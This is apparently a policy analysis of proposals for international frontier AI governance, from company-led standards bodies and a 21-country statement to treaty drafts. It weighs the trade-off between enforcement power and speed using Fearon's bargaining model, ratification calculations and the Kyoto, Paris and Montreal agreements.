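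The proposers reply that their rules would apply only to companies at the frontier. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and wants open-source representatives on the board. Anthropic's financial thresholds would exclude nearly all small companies, and its framework would forbid the agency to favour or disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to that developer's models. Altman argues that the companies should not have the final say, writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (Financial Times article, quoted in Reece, 2026).

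The exemptions address much of the complaint about cost, but each way of deciding who is exempt has a drawback. Anthropic's thresholds would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed for such a model may fall, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch the model because they measure what it can do, but the small company would then face the same process as Google. A regulator could reduce this burden by paying for the tests, but it would need funding to do so.

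Capture could also make the regulator too lenient. The companies would fund Hassabis's body, and Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has drawn similar criticism. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than full compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not label any firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG's analysis identified at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG is not a neutral observer, because it advises law firms in securities disputes, but the absence of any restricted firms is still hard to dismiss.

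Several proposals could reduce leniency. Axios reports that Hassabis wants independent members to form a majority of the board. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since public members can develop conflicts of interest too. They would fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and let companies pay only for shared testing equipment. They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access over several years, so that a developer could not withdraw its money or access when it disliked the results. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Both remedies need someone with authority over the developers. The planned Standards Authority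 has no such overseer, so it is more open to the charge of leniency than either of the American regulators that Hassabis and Amodei described.

### What governments have asked for

After the Évian summit, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised G7 leaders to accept the companies' offer of common standards, provided government and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. The governments' own proposals that autumn were more tentative.

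On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the recommendations: companies "should" introduce mandatory testing before release and let qualified outside experts assess the risks; governments "should" coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents; and UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "consider establishing" a new international body.

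That body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, which would put it at the inspection level, one below penalties. But the signatories promised only to consider creating it, and their statement that testing should be mandatory does not require any developer to test. Stanciuc reports no deadline for the body and no consequence for a developer that failed a test. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so the signatories would have to rely mainly on conditions for access to their own markets. The EU can already impose such conditions under its AI Act.

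Britain is seeking an agreement that includes the absent powers. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the prime minister, said in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", meant to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

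The key verb is "seek". The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact has a better chance of including the states that matter than the 21-country statement. But the G20 has no inspectors and works by consensus, so either country could remove anything it disliked from the text. "Independent checks" could mean anything from an auditor chosen by the company to an inspector with a right of entry. Calling the text a "compact" leaves open whether it would be a treaty, and penalties are not among its four subjects.

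### The treaty drafts

Researchers and campaigners outside government have been much more explicit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would set a computing power threshold above which a developer could work only under strict oversight. It would require audits of the models, the security that protects them from theft, and how the company makes decisions. A model can pass a safety test and still be dangerous if a hostile state can steal it or if its developer ignores warnings from its own staff.

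The international network of AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network already exists but lacks the power to compel developers. Under the treaty, a company would have to stop work because of what its model might do, even if it had broken no rule. How well a pause worked would still depend on national governments, because the institutes are national bodies and the pause would take effect through the laws of the country where the developer operates. The treaty would therefore need the consent of the United States and China to restrain most of the companies it targets.

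*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anthropic's testing rules begin at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level above which MIRI would ban training.

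MIRI's draft assumes that the parties do not trust each other, and much of it concerns verification. States would have to track AI chips and keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Parties could also ask for inspections of suspected secret sites. Because better algorithms can get the same results from fewer chips, the draft would also prohibit some kinds of AI research. That is probably its hardest rule to verify, since a few people can do research with ordinary computers and leave little for an inspector to find.

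MIRI's draft agreement would let members penalize dangerous AI development even in countries that never join, first with trade restrictions and sanctions and, if these failed, by sabotaging or destroying the hardware. This would make it much more coercive than an ordinary treaty, which binds only its parties. It could also risk war between nuclear powers. MIRI considers this risk smaller than the risk from superintelligence, but readers who think superintelligence is much less dangerous than MIRI does will disagree. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. It also warns that advances in AI could make the draft less effective, so a long negotiation might produce a treaty whose limits were already too loose.

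The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the clearest deadline. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Campaigners launched it during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The call leaves the exact limits, the inspectors and the penalties to governments, which made it easier for people with different priorities to sign. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest thing to a red line between the two leading powers is their November 2026 understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

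### Do the quicker proposals ask for less?

The table places each proposal on the five levels of power, from convening to penalising. Any timetables are the proposers' own.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Timetable | Level of power | What a violator would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | The US government and participating states | None reported | Set standards | Possible loss of access to models and markets |
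| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies that join | End of 2026 or early 2027 | Set standards | Not set out |
| Hassabis's standards body | The US government and developers | "Months" for the voluntary stage | Assess and set standards; later penalise | Nothing at first; later exclusion from the US market |
| Amodei's agency | The US Congress | Evaluators within six months of a law | Inspect and penalise | Fines and blocked releases |
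| 21-country statement | UN member states | None reported | Inspect | Not specified |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | During 2027 | Set standards, perhaps inspect | Not specified |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | States, including the US and China | No fixed date | Inspect and penalise | A pause in development |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The US and China first | No fixed date | Inspect and penalise | Sanctions and, at the extreme, destruction of hardware |
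| Call for red lines | Governments | End of 2026 | Penalise | Left to governments |

The two proposals with the most credible early dates, the Standards Authority and the first stage of Hassabis's plan, ask for less, and both would start without any power to compel a developer. The Authority's history is the best evidence of a link between speed and enforcement power, because the same companies pursued it in two forms within a few months and only the version without government power behind it could proceed. This is a single case, though, and the political resistance was to federal oversight in one country, so it does not show how other governments would have responded.

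The rest of the table fits less well. The call for red lines combined the strongest level of power with one of the earliest dates, but only by leaving all the difficult terms to governments. The 21-country statement asks its signatories for almost nothing, yet it has no date. Amodei's agency would have more power over developers than anything the 21 countries suggested, but only one legislature would have to approve it. Much of the difference in expected speed therefore seems to depend on who has to agree, as it did with the bodies governments have already created. Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals avoid years of treaty negotiation by relying on American law, but they would provide no right to inspect laboratories in China.

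## Why does giving a body more power slow its creation?

Governments take longer to create a body with real power for two main reasons. They have more to lose from bad terms, so they bargain harder, and they often need a treaty that their legislatures must approve. Political scientists have explained both mechanisms in detail but have tested them much less. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined 211 environmental treaties and found that precise targets reduced the number of ratifications, but found no such effect for monitoring or enforcement, the powers most at issue in AI.

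### What governments give up

A precise and binding rule takes more work to negotiate than a declaration. If a text says only that developers "should" test their models, diplomats can leave each government to decide what a test is. But before an inspector can act on it, the diplomats have to agree which models it covers, what counts as a failure and how a government can appeal. Precise wording also makes it clearer who will gain and who will lose, which gives the losers something definite to oppose.

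Besides these negotiating costs, a government faces sovereignty costs, meaning the freedom of action it gives up. A binding duty limits what the government may do. A body that can interpret the duty or order a remedy limits it further, because that body makes some decisions in the government's place. Bernauer and colleagues cite the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that governments find it harder to interpret an agreement in their own favour once they have delegated monitoring.

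Inspection also raises fears that inspectors will steal secrets. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts that when the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use arms inspections for spying, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese would go for the cheese. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about their models' weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

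Soft law avoids much of this delay. It is also useful when governments can't predict which rules will suit a new technology, since they can try a code of conduct and revise it without reopening a treaty. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) describes informal agreements, from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, as the most common and least studied form of international cooperation. Governments choose them to act quickly and quietly, to avoid ratification, and to keep the option of changing or abandoning the deal. Informal agreements can still cover very serious matters, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union used to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

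The disadvantage of informal agreements is that they are less credible than treaties. A state that signs a treaty stakes its national reputation on keeping it, as Lipson points out, while an informal promise is less visible and easier to reinterpret. An incident hotline can work on an informal promise because both sides want to use it in a crisis. Inspectors would have more trouble, since they need a clear right of entry when the government being inspected would prefer to keep them out.

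### Why states hold out over an agreement that will last

Before Fearon, many theorists of cooperation thought states could keep agreements without a world government as long as they cared enough about the future. A state that expects to deal with another for decades has reason not to cheat, because the other can retaliate. Theorists call this expectation a long "shadow of the future". Fearon accepted this argument but added that a long shadow also gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them longer.

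His model has two states and two phases. In the first phase, the states bargain over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. For example, two AI powers might both want a limit on training runs but disagree about whether it should preserve the leader's advantage. Each holds out, hoping the other will concede, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one does.

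Once one state concedes, the enforcement phase begins. Each state can now gain for a while by cheating as the other complies. After some delay the other state notices, and both then stop cooperating for good. A state will keep to the deal if

*r* × *D* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and *D* is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. The yearly gain from undetected cheating is *a*, the yearly cost of no cooperation is *c*, and the state's yearly benefit from the deal is *z*. Both states must meet the condition, which is easier with faster detection, more patience and a smaller gain from cheating. A more even deal also helps, because a state with poor terms has less to lose by cheating.

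The states know all this when they bargain. If they expect neither deal to hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and either can concede at once with no intention of complying. Fearon predicts that in such cases governments will sign vague agreements, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or not bargain at all. If only one deal is enforceable, the states have nothing to fight over and can accept it immediately. Long delays arise when both deals are enforceable, because a state that gets its preferred deal by holding out gains the difference in value between the two deals every year, with later years discounted.

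Let *x* and *y* be the yearly values of the two deals to the first state, with *x* the larger, and let the second state receive 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Unless one side concedes at the very start, the expected time to agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. A bigger difference between the deals lengthens the wait, and higher costs of delay shorten it. The discount rate is in the denominator, so more patient states take longer.

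In Fearon's numerical example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. This is the model's slowest outcome for those numbers. In other outcomes, one side may concede immediately.

The table below extends the example to show how patience affects both phases. It assumes, for illustration, that undetected cheating is worth 50 a year.

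| Yearly discount rate | Slowest detection at which both deals hold | Expected wait for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 6 months | 6 months |
| 10% | About 11 months | 1 year |
| 5% | About 23 months | 2 years |
| 2% | About 57 months | 5 years |

More patient states can therefore enforce a deal even with slow detection, but they take longer to agree on one. Faster detection also makes a deal easier to enforce, but the time needed to detect cheating does not appear in the formula for the wait. Fearon's result is therefore only partly captured by the common summary that easier enforcement slows bargaining. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an inspectorate that cut detection from two years to six months would make an unenforceable deal enforceable, and the states would start to bargain seriously. Cutting it again, from six months to one month, would not lengthen the wait.

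So in this model, inspectors slow an agreement mainly by making its terms worth arguing about. They could also slow it if governments expected a permanent inspectorate to last longer than a pledge. Fearon concludes that, in general, states may find it harder to agree on creating an international regime the stronger they expect it to be. Governments have less reason to bargain over short-lived deals. When central banks cooperate to steady a currency, for example, the benefits soon end, so spending months arguing over terms makes little sense.

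Rapid change in AI could shorten or prolong negotiations. Governments have less reason to hold out for better terms if they expect new models to make a deal obsolete in two years. They have more reason to hold out if they think an early lead in AI will bring lasting power, because even a short agreement could then have permanent effects.

Uncertainty about the other side can prolong the wait, because a state has to hold out to prove that it can manage without a deal. In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses each year without an agreement, somewhere between 1 and 2, but not how much its rival loses. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a state that loses 2 a year concedes at once. A state that loses 1.5 is prepared to wait about four years, and one that loses 1.1 about 17 years.

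### How well does the model fit real negotiations?

Fearon found this kind of bargaining in talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The negotiators worried much more about who would make concessions than about who would cheat. That fits the model, but Fearon doesn't compare these rounds with talks on a weaker trade agreement, so the evidence doesn't show how much time enforceability added.

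The negotiations to ban nuclear tests come closer to a comparison of treaties with and without inspections. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years bargaining over a ban on all tests. They disagreed mainly over how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow and how inspectors would carry them out. The two governments then turned to a narrower treaty that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors, and signed it that August. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory and could resume its own in response. That the two governments gave up part of the ban to get a quick agreement is some of the clearest evidence that inspection can delay a treaty.

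However, a government may stall even when inspection isn't the problem. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. The resulting bargaining power, he wrote, "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for a better settlement later, despite the cost of the arms race. American officials often said they were cautious because verification was difficult, but several historians Fearon cites think this was not their decisive reason. A government with a growing lead in AI could make the same calculation, in which case better inspection technology would not change its mind.

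The model is also much simpler than a real negotiation. Governments can usually compromise, and models that allow compromise usually predict immediate agreement when both sides know each other's interests. When they have private information, theory makes no clear prediction. In talks among several states, a group can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out, which pushes that state to settle. In talks on frontier AI, this threat would work on a middle-sized country, but hardly on the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

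Fearon acknowledges that he offers no systematic test. He could not measure governments' patience directly, so he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last. Long border disputes and quick deals between central banks fit his prediction. But these cases differ in many other ways, and technical complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics can delay a treaty without anyone holding out for a better deal.

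### What ratification adds

Domestic approval can take longer than the negotiation. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and a president whose party holds 55 seats needs at least 12 votes from outside it. In *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, Bernauer uses the US failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to show how much depends on domestic approval.

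Governments anticipate the problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that they may choose an informal organisation when domestic constraints rule out a formal one. Officials may also prefer informality because it gives them more freedom from domestic control. When states disagree about which form to use, the more powerful ones may get their way. A single state whose legislature might reject a treaty could therefore keep a body informal even if most other states wanted a treaty, provided they needed that state enough.

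A simple calculation, purely an illustration, shows how quickly the delays can add up. Suppose that five states must all ratify a treaty, and that each one that hasn't yet done so has a probability *p* of ratifying in any year, independently of the others. After *k* years, a particular state has ratified with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. All *n* states have done so with that probability raised to the power *n*. The expected wait is the sum of the chances that the treaty is still waiting after 0, 1, 2 and more years:

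expected wait = Σ [1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ], for *k* = 0, 1, 2, ...

Suppose five states must all approve a treaty, and each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so in any year until it does. The chances that at least one has still not approved after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years are 1, 0.97, 0.76, 0.49 and 0.28. Adding these and the chances for all later years gives an expected wait of about 3.8 years. A single state would take two years on average, but the treaty needs approval from even the slowest state. If inspection powers cut each state's yearly chance to 20 per cent, the expected wait rises to about 10.7 years.

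Suppose the treaty takes effect once any three of the five states ratify. Let *s* = (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that a given state still hasn't ratified after *k* years. The treaty is still not in effect after *k* years only if at least three states haven't ratified, so the term to add up becomes 10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵. The expected wait falls to 1.6 years at the higher value of *p* and 4.0 years at the lower one. The treaty with inspectors would start almost as soon as the treaty without inspectors would if it needed all five.

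| Who must ratify | 50% chance each year | 20% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| All five states | 3.8 years | 10.7 years |
| Any three | 1.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Any three, if two named states are among them | 2.7 years | 7.4 years |

Lowering the number of states that must join helps much less if two particular states must be among them, as a treaty on frontier AI might require of the United States and China.

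The drop in the yearly chance of ratification from 50 to 20 per cent is an assumption, and inspection could raise the chance in some countries. In 1963, according to Fearon, US senators demanded the on-site monitoring that the Soviet Union rejected for a full test ban. They were more willing to accept limits on their own country if they could be sure that the other side was complying. Governments also do not ratify independently. Some wait for a rival to go first, which lengthens the delay, while others follow an early group. The yearly chance can be low even for a treaty without inspectors, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows.

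### Do deeper agreements attract fewer states?

If governments are reluctant to join powerful bodies, stronger agreements should have fewer members. Researchers have studied this trade-off between depth and participation more than the trade-off between depth and speed. The two are related, because a treaty that needs many ratifications can't take effect until enough states join, but evidence about participation is not enough to show whether stronger agreements take longer to create.

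The usual argument assumes that all members follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on one level of cuts for everyone. By majority vote, the sixth state gets the level it wants. If only the five most willing states join, the third gets the stricter level it wants, so each reluctant state that joins weakens the rule for all the others.

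Gilligan argues that this result depends on all members accepting the same level of commitment. He finds that when members can accept different commitments, letting in a reluctant state need not weaken anyone else's. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave countries different emission limits, and India joined the GATT early despite being one of the most protectionist countries in the world. Some agreements do need a single level, such as a currency union with a shared money supply.

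In his numerical example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. If all five sign, the fifth cuts its emissions only to 1.34 units. The state that proposes the treaty emits 0.51 and the other three emit 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four leave out the fifth, it continues to emit two units and the three states that did not propose the treaty cut theirs only to 0.33 each, which brings the total to about 3.5. A reluctant member is still useful because its modest cut gives the others a reason to make larger ones.

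This reasoning applies better to some parts of AI governance than others. A country with no frontier developers could join an inspection treaty and take on hardly any duties without weakening the rules for countries that have such developers. The reasoning is harder to apply to direct rivals. The United States would be unlikely to open its laboratories to inspectors if China's stayed closed, so the two might insist on identical terms, at least on the right of access.

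Different commitments may also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that states can tailor terms through separate bilateral agreements, but the costs of negotiating then multiply with the number of agreements. There is no delay in Gilligan's model, because the states accept the first proposal. He also assumes that a treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so none of them can stay out and still enjoy the benefits. In his example, the reluctant state would be slightly better off if the other four went ahead without it.

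In a later paper, *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off affects the first trade agreement among a large group, whose members want different things, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. A new AI body would be a first agreement, so their argument implies that it would face the trade-off.

### What 211 environmental treaties show

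Bernauer and colleagues tested whether states avoid treaties that demand more of them. They counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, had each received by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They also recorded whether each text contained specific numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement, assistance or a secretariat. Their model controlled for each treaty's subject and how many years it had been open.

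| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Precise duties seem to put governments off, but provisions for checking compliance do not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to attract members. Aid appears especially effective at attracting them, even though some treaties that offer it also set specific targets. The negative result for secretariats surprised Bernauer and colleagues, who suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may also have more ambitious aims. If so, the secretariat itself may not be what discourages states.

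The results for monitoring and enforcement offer limited reassurance. The standard errors that Bernauer and colleagues report are so large that either feature could reduce ratifications by about a fifth or increase them by more than two fifths. They also coded each feature only as present or absent, so a duty to send in reports could count the same as a right to search a factory. They accept that most of the enforcement provisions may be "little more than nominal". If so, AI negotiators can learn little from the finding about how giving inspectors a right to enter laboratories would affect ratification.

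In 2016, two of the co-authors, Spilker and Koubi, found instead that states were less likely to ratify treaties that combined strong obligations with monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement. Both findings may hold if monitoring deters states only when a treaty's obligations are demanding. But the 2013 analysis included a test for this kind of combined effect and showed no sign that these features together deterred states more strongly.

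A deeper problem is that the data include a treaty only after governments have agreed on a text. They omit strong proposals that failed and the earlier, stronger versions of treaties that negotiators weakened to attract members. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states. A trade-off could therefore be severe during negotiations but barely appear in the ratification figures.

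Adjusting for the years each treaty was open gives some indication of how quickly countries ratified it, but not of how long it took to negotiate. Gilligan noted in 2004 that there was little data on how long bargaining had lasted, except for a few famous agreements. A direct test would need to compare negotiating times across a large set of weak and strong agreements, and neither Gilligan, Fearon nor Bernauer and colleagues make that comparison.

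The case for a trade-off is therefore strongest when a treaty imposes precise duties and cannot take effect until particular states ratify it. Statistical evidence suggests that precise duties make states reluctant to ratify, and reluctance in any of those states delays the whole treaty. The claim that inspectors cause delay rests on Fearon's reasoning, a few negotiations such as those on the test ban, and ratification studies that disagree. It is plausible, but the size of the effect is an assumption. None of this work shows whether a right to inspect would delay an AI treaty by six months or ten years.

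## What did climate and ozone agreements gain and lose by choosing speed or enforcement?

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which later added a penalty for missed targets, took more than seven years from its adoption to enter into force. The Paris Agreement has no penalty and took less than 11 months, but countries' pledges under it fall far short of its goals. These two treaties fit the idea that there is a trade-off between speed and enforcement. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception, because it restricted trade with non-members and still took effect within 16 months.

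| Agreement | From negotiating mandate to agreed text | From agreed text to entry into force | Penalty for missing a target | Cost of staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 2 years 6 months (1985–87) | 15 months (1989) | Possible loss of treaty privileges, including trade rights | Trade restrictions |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2 years 8 months (1995–97) | 7 years 2 months (2005) | Lower emissions limit in the next period | None |
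| Paris Agreement | 4 years (2011–15) | 11 months (2016) | None | None |

The Paris Agreement was fast only between adoption and entry into force. Its negotiators took longer to agree on a text than those of the Kyoto Protocol or the Montreal Protocol, even though they were not writing a penalty for noncompliance.

### Kyoto's penalty

Both climate treaties grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, but sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. Governments added limits in the Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A country could also comply by buying unused allowances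 or credits from abroad. Developing countries, including China, had no limits.

A Compliance Committee supervised these duties through two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice, while the enforcement branch, with ten members, could impose consequences. It could suspend a country from selling allowances, require a plan for returning to compliance, and reduce the country's limit for the next period by 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess emissions. If a country had a limit *L* and emitted *E*, its next limit would therefore fall by

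1.3 × (*E* − *L*)

The extra 0.3 works like interest on a loan. Without it, a government would lose nothing by postponing its cuts. Over a five-year period, a 30 per cent surcharge amounts to about 5.4 per cent a year.

The enforcement branch did use some of its powers. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from carbon trading because the country's system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules, and it lifted the suspension that November after Greece improved the system. It later suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others, for similar faults. These cases show that an international body can discipline governments over the quality of their data, at least when it can take away something they want to keep.

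The penalty for excess emissions was much weaker. It took effect only in the next period, whose limits governments had yet to negotiate, so a country that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser limit to offset it. A country could also refuse any limit for the next period, as Japan and Russia did. The penalty's legal status was doubtful too. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment before any consequence could bind the parties, but governments adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision and never passed the amendment.

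Canada's case shows how little the penalty could do. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, which limited it to about 2.8 billion tonnes over the five years, but it emitted about 3.5 billion. The excess of 0.7 billion tonnes would have meant deducting about 0.9 billion from its limit for a second five-year period, or nearly a third if that limit had stayed the same.

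The Kyoto Protocol allowed any party to leave with one year's notice under Article 27, and it set no penalty for leaving. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the first commitment period ended and long before anyone could calculate how far its emissions had exceeded its target. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would mean sending about C$14 billion to other countries to buy credits.

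Most other countries did comply. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), found that all 36 countries that fully took part met their limits. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and made up the difference through the carbon market. But full compliance is weak evidence that the protocol required deep cuts. Together, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed, and Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", the spare allowances of countries such as Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy before the protocol existed.

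### What the American refusal cost

The United States did more to delay Kyoto than the enforcement branch did. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would limit American emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries such as China, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The penalty cannot explain this vote, because governments did not settle the compliance rules until 2001. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

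The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto. The protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17 per cent, so the other industrialised countries, with about 47 per cent, could not reach the threshold without Russia. Russia won larger credits for its forests in 2001 and delayed ratification until November 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

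American absence also weakened the carbon market, because the United States would probably have been its largest buyer. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part, the group's margin below its emissions limits would have been 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. The limits would still not have been tight overall, but more of the spare allowances would have had a buyer.

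The Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period went worse than its first. Governments adopted new limits in the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, but the amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties to take effect. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, so it was legally binding for only the last day of the period it was meant to govern. Many countries with limits kept to them voluntarily in the meantime.

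### What Paris gave up

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Most of the agreement's binding duties concern procedure. Each party must submit a pledge, replace it every five years and report on its emissions. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge, but it doesn't have to succeed. A government that submits a weak target and misses it may therefore have broken no rule, provided it tried and filed its reports.

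Article 15 creates a committee that must promote compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Its 12 members can open a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a compulsory report. They can then talk to the government, help it find assistance, recommend an action plan or publish a finding of fact. They cannot judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough. In terms of the five levels of power, the committee can assess some kinds of non-compliance but cannot inspect or penalise.

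This design allowed President Barack Obama to accept the agreement in September 2016 without a vote in the Senate, where he almost certainly could not have found 67 votes. His administration treated it as an executive agreement, which a president can conclude on existing authority. The administration argued that the Senate had already approved the 1992 convention, that domestic law already covered the necessary measures, and that the agreement contained no new binding targets for emissions. The final draft nearly undermined this reasoning because it stated that developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission cuts. American officials insisted on changing the word to "should" before they would agree to the text.

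The second interval was very short. The United States and China joined on the same day, and the agreement met its conditions for entry into force, which were similar to Kyoto's, within about a month. The third interval, from entry into force to working institutions, was much longer. Governments did not agree on most of the detailed rules until December 2018, and the Article 15 committee first met in 2020.

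The pledges remain much too small to meet the Paris goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares them with the necessary cuts every year. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP's October 2026 report found that current pledges, even if fully carried out, would reduce global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The most ambitious path still available would require a 45 per cent cut. On that path, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C and fall back to 1.5°C by 2100.

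Present pledges would not keep warming below 2°C. That would require a 24 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The most ambitious national pledges would leave emissions that year 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world is heading for 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they only continue current policies.

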